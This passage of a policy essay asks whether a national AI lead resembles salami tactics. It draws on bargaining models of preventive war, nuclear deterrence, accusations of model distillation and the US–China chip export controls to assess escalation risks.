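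A lead of the same number of months can become much more valuable if research speeds up. If effective compute doubled every month, a four-month lead would mean sixteen times the effective compute. With the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, four months would bring more than three years of progress at the old rate. This is a better argument for worrying about recursion than the claim that rivals would stop making progress, because it holds even if they copy every advance with the same delay.

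The rival might also fail to follow the same path. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it from competing even if it had the same models, and Epoch AI similarly notes that a company with ten times the chips can run many more AI researchers. In that case the lead would grow longer as well as more valuable.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

AI already speeds up AI research to some extent. In April 2026 Epoch AI called the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI, which suggests a larger effect.

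But the pace will keep getting faster only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find. If every doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from four months, the tenth would take just under seven weeks. If every doubling took 10 per cent longer, the tenth would take more than nine months, even with AI doing much of the work. METR's estimate compares one period with another, so it fits a single jump in speed as well as the beginning of a runaway process, and nothing published so far shows the process sustaining itself.

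The measured gaps also don't show whether Anthropic's rivals have sped up too. Suppose a builder four months ahead doubled its speed and its rival did not. Nine months later, the rival would need 13 months at its own pace to reach the builder's current level. But researchers who measured the gap by how long ago the builder was at the rival's level would find only six and a half months. The increase from four months to six and a half is about as large as the difference between Epoch AI's two ways of scoring the same open-weight models. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap in hacking is consistent with rivals either keeping pace or falling behind. The published gaps also leave out unreleased models, where most of Anthropic's speed-up appeared.

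### When a lead would behave like territory

An AI lead would start to resemble occupied land if the country that held it could stop building for a few years and still be ahead. On present evidence, the United States could not. It might lose most of its lead if it paused for six months to a year, although Chinese companies would have less to copy and might slow down as they caught up.

Installed compute is the part of an AI lead that comes closest to lasting. In Delaney's account of how the United States might salami-slice its way to superintelligence, the country gradually expands its computing capacity and the size of its training runs. The added capacity would stay useful for some years, whereas a rival may match the model from a given training run within months. Even so, the capacity would preserve a lead only while the rival could not build as much.

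Self-sustaining feedback could make a lead last longer if the rival could not get the same feedback soon afterwards. The builder would still have to keep running its AI researchers to stay ahead, but its rival might have no realistic way to catch up. A builder could also make its lead permanent by using it against the rival. Delaney suggests that a country far enough ahead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development. In the illustrative model, that would halt the rival's growth, and the builder could then stop without losing its lead. The builder would also be taking something from its rival, as a state does when it seizes land.

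## Can a country lose its position to small steps that take nothing from it?

A country that would do worse in a war may have to concede more in peace, so it could lose its position to a rival's AI lead even if the rival takes nothing from it directly. It would have to settle for less in each negotiation than in the one before. This is the best argument for comparing an AI lead to salami tactics, because the concessions add up as slices of territory would. The argument holds only if AI changes what each side would get from a war, and between nuclear powers that is doubtful.

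### How the loss shows up

Suppose the builder and its rival share something worth 100 a year, such as the fishing, trade and influence in a disputed sea, and each gets 50. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the value and give the winner the rest. Today the rival has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so a war is worth 48 a year to it on average (60 per cent of 80) and 32 to the builder. Both are better off keeping their 50. Then AI starts to improve the builder's armed forces, and the rival's chance of winning falls by three percentage points a year for ten years.

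| Year | Rival's chance of winning | What a war is worth to the builder | Least the rival must give up to keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 32 | 0 |
| 7 | 39% | 48.8 | 0 |
| 8 | 36% | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 33% | 53.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 30% | 56 | 6 |

For seven years the rival concedes nothing, because the builder would do worse by fighting than by keeping its half. In the eighth year a war becomes worth more than 50 to the builder, so the rival has to offer it something. By the tenth year the rival must give up at least 6 a year, and it could lose as much as 26 if the builder bargains hard, because a war is by then worth only 24 to the rival.

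These concessions are real losses, and the builder may well demand them a little at a time. But the change that made them possible happened inside the builder's own borders.

### The commitment problem

A rival that sees this coming might ask the builder to promise never to demand more than half. The builder could promise sincerely, but in ten years it would gain by breaking its word, and no court or police force can make a powerful state keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The rival may decide to fight while it still has a 60 per cent chance of winning, even though both countries would be better off if the promise were binding.

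German leaders feared losing their position in this way before the First World War. Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due to finish in 1917, and it was using French loans to build railways that would bring its troops to the German border faster. None of this took anything from Germany. By the German foreign minister's later account, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war that began that summer.

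### Powell's condition

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when the declining side will fight. Both sides in his model know everything relevant about each other, so misunderstanding cannot cause a war.

Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war will drop from 60 to 30 per cent in a single step next year. From then on the builder could get 56 a year by fighting, so it will never accept less, and the rival can get at most 44. A war today would give the rival 48 a year. If the rival cares about the future almost as much as the present, one good year before the drop makes little difference to it, and it attacks.

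In general, if *d* is the fraction of the benefits that war destroys and Δ is the amount by which the rival's chance of winning will fall, then sufficiently patient states will fight when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The rival attacks if it would lose more by waiting than both countries together would lose by fighting. When war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the rival attacks if its chance of winning will fall by more than 25 percentage points. It would attack to avoid a fall from 60 to 30 per cent, but not a fall from 60 to 40.

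Each of the ten yearly falls is three points, far below 25, so Powell's condition does not predict war in the gradual case, although the rival ends up equally weak. The gradual case is peaceful because of the time it takes, and the size of the steps has little to do with it. It therefore does not show that small steps are safe.

Suppose both governments value each year's benefits 5 per cent less than the previous year's. With this weighting, the table compares the average yearly value of a war now with that of the best peace the rival could count on.

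| How the rival's chance falls from 60 to 30 per cent | Best peace for the rival | War now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, a year from now | 47 | 48 | War |
| Ten steps of 3 points, one a year | 66 | 48 | Peace possible |
| Ten steps of 3 points, all within one year | 47 | 48 | War |

In the slow case, the builder is weak for a decade and can let the rival have most of the 100 during that time. In the fast case, it has only one year to make concessions, and even the whole 100 would not be enough because the rival would want 124. Dividing the fast shift into ten parts does not change this, since the builder still has only one year.

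Powell's condition covers only the next period, meaning the time between one settlement and the next. War is certain when the condition holds, but it can also happen when the condition doesn't, as in the last row. In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015), Krainin derived a broader condition for shifts over many periods and concluded that slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay.

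The more patient the governments are, the slower the shift must be to avoid war. In the example, a government that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year will accept the fall from 60 to 30 per cent if it takes longer than about 17 months. At 2 per cent a year, the fall must take nearly four years, and at 1 per cent more than seven. A very patient rival might therefore fight over a shift that takes most of a decade. But if the total fall is less than 25 points, peace is possible at any speed.

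Krainin's point about delay seems especially relevant to AI. If the builder improves slowly for some years before an expected intelligence recursion, the rival has good reason to keep the peace during the slow years and attack just before the recursion. The builder would therefore learn little from the rival's patience about what it would do later.

The record of ordinary economic growth is more reassuring. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points to the rapid growth of Japan and West Germany relative to the United States in the 1980s. Neither country turned its wealth into a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated either as a security threat. But both were American allies, so the example is weaker evidence about the United States and China.

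### Fearon's model of gradual concessions

In Powell's example, the builder gets stronger whatever the two countries agree. By contrast, a state that takes a district gains its people, taxes and defensible hills, which help it take the next one. Maass's model of salami tactics leaves out this effect, but it is central to Fearon's model in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996).

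In each round of Fearon's model, one state announces a new division of the territory as a fait accompli. The second state accepts it or starts a war that will eliminate one of them. Each state's share of the territory in the previous round determines its chance of winning. The second state therefore fights with its old strength if it attacks at once, but if it accepts, the first has time to put its gains to military use.

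Fearon's victim knows what is coming, whereas the rival that Maass describes lets slices go partly because it doesn't foresee the rest. That victim still never fights, as long as neither state likes gambling, the territory can be divided as finely as the states wish, and small changes in territory make only small changes in the odds of winning a war. The stronger bargainer can then always find a slice so small that accepting it is as good for the victim as fighting, so, in Fearon's words, "salami tactics generally work".

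The victim's foresight makes each slice smaller. Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, and a war would harm the victim as much as permanently losing a fifth of all the territory. Suppose also that both states discount the future by 5 per cent a round. If territory added nothing to strength, the rival could take that fifth at once. Because territory does add strength, the rival can take at most a hundredth of the total each round. It needs twenty rounds to take the same fifth, and it keeps taking more after that.

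Whether the encroachment ever stops depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. When a little more land makes a state much more likely to win, the state that starts out larger eventually eliminates the smaller one or nearly does. When the effect is weak, the unwillingness of a state losing land to give up more grows faster than its strength declines, and the two states settle into a stable balance. Fearon noted that many scholars think nuclear weapons put the major powers in this second situation.

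In the model, war becomes possible again when a small concession makes the other side's odds of winning jump. Fearon's examples are land beyond a river or mountain range, and the Golan Heights. A state might give up a few kilometres, but not the ones that protect its capital, because the other side can't promise to stop once it has crossed them. In Fearon's version, a jump of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell thought this result fragile because it assumes that the cost of war becomes trivial compared with the benefits of a long future. He found that if war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the benefits, only a large jump is sure to cause war. If war destroys a fifth of them, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points.

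An AI lead mostly resembles Powell's example more than Fearon's, because it grows whether or not the rival agrees. But it could have a counterpart to Fearon's river. AI capability could rise smoothly while the odds of winning a war hardly changed, until one ordinary-looking improvement let a country track every enemy submarine. The size of each improvement would then be a poor guide to the danger it posed to the rival.

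### Can the builder buy its rival off?

In the ten-year example, the two countries can avoid war, but only if the builder pays the rival. If they kept their even split until the builder could demand more, the rival would average about 46 a year and would do better to fight. The rival needs roughly 4 more a year during the decade to make waiting worthwhile, and it needs to be confident that the payments will continue. If the builder might stop paying as it grew stronger, the rival would want more of the money early on.

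A country with a fast-growing AI economy could probably afford this. The sudden case is harder because the rival wants 124 in a year when the dispute is worth only 100, but a rich builder could make up the difference with money or technology from outside the dispute. Whatever it hands over has to be hard to take back. Internet access to an AI model is a poor choice because the builder can switch it off at any time. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are a better one because the builder can't take them back once the rival has copied them.

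Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't simply give up some of its future strength. He extends the usual model by letting states bargain over the military resources that determine each side's chance of winning, as well as over territory. War then never happens in the model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising state can credibly promise not to demand more later by giving up the resources it would need to do so.

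States do negotiate in this way. Chadefaux's examples include the Cuban missile crisis, when the superpowers bargained over the missiles themselves, and the 1987 treaty by which they gave up intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He also cites the French prime minister René Viviani's order of 30 July 1914 that French troops withdraw ten kilometres from the German border. Germany declared war on France four days later, so giving up an advantage doesn't always help, particularly when the other side is worried about another country.

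For AI, the equivalent would be for the builder to limit its own compute or transfer chips to its rival. Chadefaux warns that third parties, domestic politics and the many uses of some resources can keep such bargains from being worthwhile. All three would be problems here. Hospitals and online shops use the same chips that a military could use to plan a war, so a government that gave them up would lose income as well as military power. It would also have to worry about every other country building AI. American export controls do the opposite of such a transfer by restricting rivals' access to chips.

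Chadefaux also shows that Fearon's peaceful result depends on both states caring equally about the future. If one is more patient, bargaining over the sources of power can fail. A democracy with frequent elections and a government with a thirty-year plan might easily differ in patience.

### Building in secret

The builder can only compensate its rival for a shift in power that the rival knows about. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the large, rapid shifts that threaten peace usually come from deliberate military investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme, rather than from economic growth. If the rival can see the investment, its threat of a preventive war deters the builder from making it, and there is no war. If the investment is hard to see, the builder may be tempted to finish it in secret and present the result as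 a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion, sometimes when there is no programme. Debs and Monteiro see the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a case of this kind.

With the earlier numbers, a rival could reasonably attack over a project that doesn't exist. Suppose it suspects a hidden project that would cut its chance of winning a war from 60 to 30 per cent next year. If the project exists, the rival gets 50 this year and at most 44 a year after that, an average of about 44. If it doesn't, the rival keeps getting 50 a year for ever. War is worth 48 a year, so the rival should attack if it thinks the project is more than about 35 per cent likely to exist, even if it thinks the project probably doesn't.

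An AI lead shifts power through both ordinary growth and deliberate investment. Most of the lead comes from companies that expect to make money, which looks like the ordinary growth that Debs and Monteiro consider less dangerous. A government project to build superintelligence would be a deliberate investment, but it could start inside a company that had been growing normally for years, so a rival might not notice the change of purpose.

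Better information wouldn't necessarily ease tensions, because it could also confirm the rival's fears. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure what Hitler wanted and kept making concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned more, they became more willing to fight. Days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." If the United States were about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, China might conclude from greater openness that it had to act soon.

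Governments can also misjudge a shift in power when nobody is hiding anything. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that leaders act on the shift they expect. Researchers find expected shifts hard to measure because they usually have data only on existing power. For AI, leaders themselves have little evidence. They would have to guess how fast a rival's models will improve, how much better models will help its armed forces, and how much that will change the outcome of a hypothetical war. An error at any stage could make a ten-year decline look like an emergency, or an emergency look like a ten-year decline.

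### What can a lead extract from a nuclear power?

The example so far assumes that war destroys a fifth of what the two countries are disputing. If war destroyed half, Powell's condition could never hold, because the rival's chance of winning would have to fall by more than 100 percentage points. The rival could also keep its 50 without conceding anything, since even a builder certain to win would get only 50 by fighting. A nuclear war would probably destroy far more than half of whatever they were disputing, so as long as the rival can retaliate, the builder's growing strength should gain it little in negotiations.

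Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI will probably not remove a nuclear-armed country's ability to retaliate. He uses North Korea to show how much this ability protects a country. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Today its weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and America's thousands of extra warheads have given Washington no noticeable power to make it stop its weapons programme. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent.

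He gives several reasons why AI would struggle to change this. An attacker trying to destroy a well-protected arsenal in one strike needs thousands of steps to go right, and it can never rehearse the full operation. Without real test data, no computer could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. A cyberattack on the opponent's communications might work without missiles, but the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would then have to invade, stage a coup or strike the weapons themselves. Nuclear states can also disconnect their command systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

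The opposing view is that superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that the countries that have it "will wield complete dominance" over those that don't. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine what follows from this claim without defending it. They say superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrence and military capability leapt ahead extremely quickly. If capability improved gradually, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level.

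In the example, superintelligence would matter most by making war much less destructive for the country that built it. A perfect missile defence could cut the share of the benefits that war destroys from more than half back to a fifth or less, and the commitment problem would then return in full. But Katzke and Futerman's second requirement suggests that a lead built in small steps is the kind least likely to have this effect, because rivals would have time to develop new kinds of weapon in response. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence could stop.

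Fearon has the stronger case on present evidence. He gives specific reasons why a disarming strike is hard, whereas the claim of complete dominance rests on abilities that nobody can describe in detail. He admits he has no answer if AI could control the minds of an opponent's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might not then be among anyone's five biggest problems. He also accepts that restoring a threatened deterrent could be expensive and dangerous. If governments hid nuclear bombs in each other's cities, they would still be mutually vulnerable, but few people would call the situation stable.

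Even if Fearon is right, a government might not believe him. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same volume, warns that a state that thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Katzke and Futerman think such a state might choose a limited attack with conventional or cyber weapons, hoping the builder would not risk nuclear war in reply. They see three conditions under which a builder could race without a serious risk of war: its rivals don't understand the stakes, can't see the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. A rival close behind therefore has less reason to attack, so a gap of several months may be safer than a gap of several years.

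Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than they protect its smaller interests. In 2020 Chinese troops moved into areas along the disputed Himalayan border that Indian troops had patrolled, although both countries have nuclear weapons. A builder with better drones, cyber weapons and intelligence might win more such contests.

Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers over larger stakes to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country with weaker conventional forces can keep bidding while it is losing on the battlefield, so how much each side cares about the prize matters at least as much as who has the stronger army. He names Taiwan among the places where such a contest could happen. A lead in AI might help the United States sink Chinese ships in the Taiwan Strait, but it would not make Americans care more about the island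 than the Chinese government does.

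## Which moves in the AI contest do take something from a rival, step by step?

Building AI at home takes nothing that a rival already held, but some other moves do take something away. Companies copy competitors' models without permission, governments cut off supplies that a rival had been buying, and both sides try to get other countries to rely on their chips, cloud services and models. Maass's definition of salami tactics requires a rivalry, a fait accompli, limited steps and the prospect of more. Export controls on chips fit this definition best, although the country imposing them is the one already ahead.

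### Copying a rival's models

In January 2026, in the clearest recent case of theft, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was involved with start-ups in China. There is no equally well-documented public case of a state stealing the weights of a leading model. Stealing the weights would give the thief the whole model at once rather than slice by slice.

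Distillation, or training on another model's answers, does happen step by step. Developers often legitimately distill their own models, but the dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service. A single answer reveals almost nothing, so the copier has to collect a great many.

The scale of the accusations grew quickly during 2026. In February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Seven months later, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, or about 1.6 million a day, and another 23 million to Moonshot.

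Anthropic also said that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, shown them the answers as if its Kimi models had written them, and kept some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 55 per account, which could easily look like ordinary use.

The US government made similar accusations. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios issued a memorandum in April about "deliberate, industrial-scale" distillation by entities in China. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies called distillation the core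 of these companies' development strategy and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

Outsiders can't check most of this. The Next Web's *China accuses the US of 'AI hegemonism' and threatens countermeasures* pointed out in July that nobody had independently audited Anthropic's count of Moonshot's traffic, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' dates for DeepSeek also can't be right as written. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 it distilled a list of American models to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3.

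Still, OpenAI has described the same kind of conduct. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, in IBTimes UK, reports that on 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, with a core group linked to Moonshot. Chinese companies probably distilled American models on a large scale, but how much this improved their own models is far less certain.

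Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that American officials were ignoring how soon Chinese models came out after American ones. The point about timing is somewhat persuasive for K3. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it partly on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. A few weeks would be tight, though a developer can add distilled data late in training.

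If the accusations are broadly true, distillation fits parts of Maass's definition very well. Each exchange is far too small to fight over, and more always follow. Companies do the copying, so a government can deny responsibility, much as Madison disavowed his agent in Florida. But distillation is hardly a fait accompli, because a distiller hopes the victim never notices. Anthropic also still has Claude after somebody copies it, but it loses exclusivity, and so the United States loses some of its lead.

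The victim can't get back what it has lost, because nobody can remove whatever Alibaba's models learned from Claude. It can only make the next slice harder to take. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that new defences have cut the extraction by 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic also expects a permanent game of cat and mouse, and says it has not yet faced a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around the defences. IBTimes UK relays anonymous claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's models.

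American retaliation has been mild. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. By late July, according to The Next Web, Washington had threatened sanctions but had not put any company on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods, over distillation. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that copying would be less worthwhile. This is a milder version of the covert sabotage in the MAIM proposal, and it works only if the rival takes the bad data itself.

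### Cutting off a rival's chips

The United States imposes its export controls on chips openly. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the country used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips.

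This was odd to announce if the aim was to move quietly in small steps, since he was telling China in advance that there was no natural stopping point. He was more reassuring in April 2023, when he said the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" and were not the blockade that Beijing called them.

| Date | American step | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences, which it normally refuses, for the best AI chips and chipmaking machines | Complains to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December |
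| October 2023 | Extends the controls to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Announces controls on graphite exports three days later |
| December 2024 | Restricts advanced memory and adds 140 companies, mostly Chinese, to the Entity List | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day |
| April 2025 | Halts sales of the H20, another reduced Nvidia chip | Had already put controls on seven rare earths that month, over tariffs |
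| July 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume | Discourages companies from buying them |
| September 2025 | Extends restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies | Widens its rare-earth controls in October |
| November 2025 | Suspends the rule on subsidiaries for a year | Suspends the wider rare-earth controls for a year |
| January 2026 | Starts to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Restricts imports of the H200 |

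Before the US export controls of October 2022, a Chinese company could order the same Nvidia chips as an American one. The controls stopped it from buying more, but it kept the chips it already had. Spain lost more at Baton Rouge because it lost territory it already held, not just access to a willing seller.

The American view is that a state does not owe its rival technology that could strengthen the rival's army. The judges in the Nicaragua case gave this some support when they held that a state is "not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless a treaty or some other legal obligation requires it. But they also found that the American embargo on Nicaragua broke a 1956 treaty between the two countries. China argues that the chip controls violate WTO rules, and the United States replies that the WTO is the wrong place to settle questions of national security.

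Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to keep China behind. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States in September of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, the technology researcher Tian Feng accused American companies of trying to "kick away the ladder". The ministry and Tian were both responding to the distillation charges, which Chinese officials treat as part of the same attempt.

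The controls may be lawful and still take away something Chinese companies had relied on under an established trading arrangement. China had a weaker stake in that arrangement than Spain had in its forts, but it never had any stake in a data centre in Texas.

### How China answered

Retaliation in *Salami Tactics* includes economic sanctions, which harm the country imposing them much less than war would. In the earlier example, the rival should fight only over losses of more than 20. Suppose a trade measure does the rival 1 unit of harm, instead of the 10 from war, and has the same even chance of working. The rival should then use it as soon as its losses pass 2, so few slices would be too small to answer.

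China's behaviour roughly fits this. It answered the 2022 restrictions after two months, the 2023 restrictions after three days and the December 2024 restrictions the next day. Maass warns that a victim who retaliates somewhere else may escalate the conflict without recovering what it lost, but China seems to have recovered something. When the H20 went back on sale in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that this was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. That autumn the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries when China suspended its wider rare-earth controls. Minerals may not be the only reason, since the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs and Nvidia was lobbying hard to sell its chips.

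China's mineral controls are themselves a form of slicing, because they cut off supply in steps. China produces nearly all the world's gallium, which chipmakers and defence companies use. It required licences for gallium and germanium exports in 2023, banned sales of both to the United States in 2024 and extended its controls to rare earths in 2025. The rules of October 2025 would have covered goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The United States already applied a similar principle to foreign products made with American technology.

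Both sides keep suspended measures ready for use. China extended the pause on its wider rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. It extended the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that the general licensing system and a ban on exports to American military users remain in place. A suspended ban takes very little from American buyers today, but they know China could take much more in January.

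Smaller exchanges follow the same pattern. In June 2026, after the United States barred some leading Chinese technology companies from defence contracts, China stopped exporting goods with military uses to ten American companies, according to PBS News' *China hits back at U.S. sanctions on tech giants* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce said the American list had left it "no choice", and the finance ministry excluded the products of 46 American companies from government purchasing.

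### A slice the victim does not want back

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, and President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. One condition of the January rule, listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, limited a seller's shipments to China to half of what it shipped to American customers for domestic use. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number the two had asked to sell. These figures come from a congressional report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

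Few H200 chips reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without publicly explaining why. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions were needed.

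Beijing had been limiting the sales too. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, because the government wants companies to buy domestic chips. A state would hardly refuse to take back a lost district, but chips are useful to China only if it can count on getting more of them, and Washington has changed the rules almost every year since 2022. Buying Nvidia's chips again would also slow the growth of China's own suppliers. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang made a related argument, that keeping American chipmakers out could help their Chinese competitors.

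Washington has meanwhile moved to restrict Chinese firms' remote access to the same chips. In November 2026 Huang resigned amid questions about his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* describes a rule that followed a few days later, requiring companies to get licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Chinese firms that had legally rented computing power through those countries could lose it, even if the rules on what Nvidia may sell them directly stay the same.

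### Winning third countries one at a time

Salami tactics can win influence as well as land. In AI, one side could do this by getting other countries to rely on its technology. Each contract for chips or cloud services is small, but enough of them could leave a whole region running on that side's systems.

The supplier gains leverage because it can stop supplying. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. A similar suspension could do more harm to a government that ran its hospitals on a foreign cloud service.

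Open-weight models give a supplier much less leverage than chips do. In its July statement, China's Ministry of Commerce noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. These companies depend on Chinese technology to some extent, but they could keep using the models they had if Beijing stopped releasing new ones.

Before a contract is signed, the choice of supplier belongs to the third country, so the rival loses only a customer or the chance of one. These losses are usually visible because governments like to announce big technology deals, but it is harder to tell how much a country has come to rely on those deals.

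In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's AI chips might break American export rules. About a week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national AI project would run on Huawei's chips, and within days the government backed away from her remarks. The decision was easy to reverse that early. Reversal was harder for Britain, which in 2020 ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government expected this to delay the new networks by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

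This kind of competition involves no fait accompli, because the third country agrees to the deal. A rival that loses one contract can make a better offer for the next, an option Spain did not have after it lost Baton Rouge.

However, a supplier can use salami tactics against the countries that depend on it. Companies in Malaysia or Brazil that had planned their data centres around American chips now have to apply for licences, and Washington could add conditions later. The five countries in the November rule can't easily retaliate, because they need the chips. But they are not rivals of the United States, and the Commerce Department says it still wants the world to adopt American technology. Each new condition also gives them another reason to consider Huawei's chips, which limits how far Washington can go.

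### The closest match

Of these moves, the chip controls come closest to salami tactics. Each time Washington tightened them, it changed an existing trade with its rival without China's agreement. Each step was too narrow to be worth a war, and China had reason to expect more. China learned of each one immediately and had to decide whether to accept it or widen the trade conflict. Distillation takes something more plainly forbidden, but it relies on the victim not noticing.

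The controls still differ from a land grab in ways that matter for an AI lead. They cost the country that imposes them, and Nvidia alone took a $4.5 billion charge after the halt to H20 sales in April 2025. Washington can restore access by issuing licences, and sometimes has. The controls also lose value as China learns to make its own chips, whereas a captured river fort stays just as useful to its new owner after the old one builds another elsewhere.

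A Chinese official who accuses the United States of salami tactics therefore has a reasonable case about the chip rules but a poor one about data centres in Texas. The effects of the two are hard to separate, because the chip rules are one reason the American advantage in compute has lasted. If the United States leads by seven months, nobody can reliably say how much of that lead comes from what it built and how much from what it stopped China from buying.

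## Can small steps wear down a red line or an agreed limit on AI?

The American chip controls wore down a trading arrangement that China had relied on. Small steps can also wear down a commitment, such as a government's threat to act if a rival's AI goes too far, or a treaty that caps what both countries may build. A country that edges past such a limit takes no territory and may do so entirely within its own borders. But each time the other country lets it go a little further, that other country's next objection is harder to believe.

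Gradual steps work well against a rival that compares each step with the one before, but much less well against a rival that keeps track of the total change. Iran's nuclear programme, the closest real case, complicates this, because Iran's adversaries tracked the total for years and still held off from open attack until attacking became less risky.

### Growing too smoothly to provoke anyone

The MAIM proposal relies on states threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. In his December 2025 article, Delaney doubts that a rival could tell when to carry out the threat. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single event, an AI project has no definite point at which it becomes dangerous enough to attack. The United States could add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs so gradually that China never saw a jump that prompted it to act.

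If the largest American training run grew by 10 per cent a month, it would be about three times as large after a year and about 31 times as large after three years, although no month would look much different from the last.

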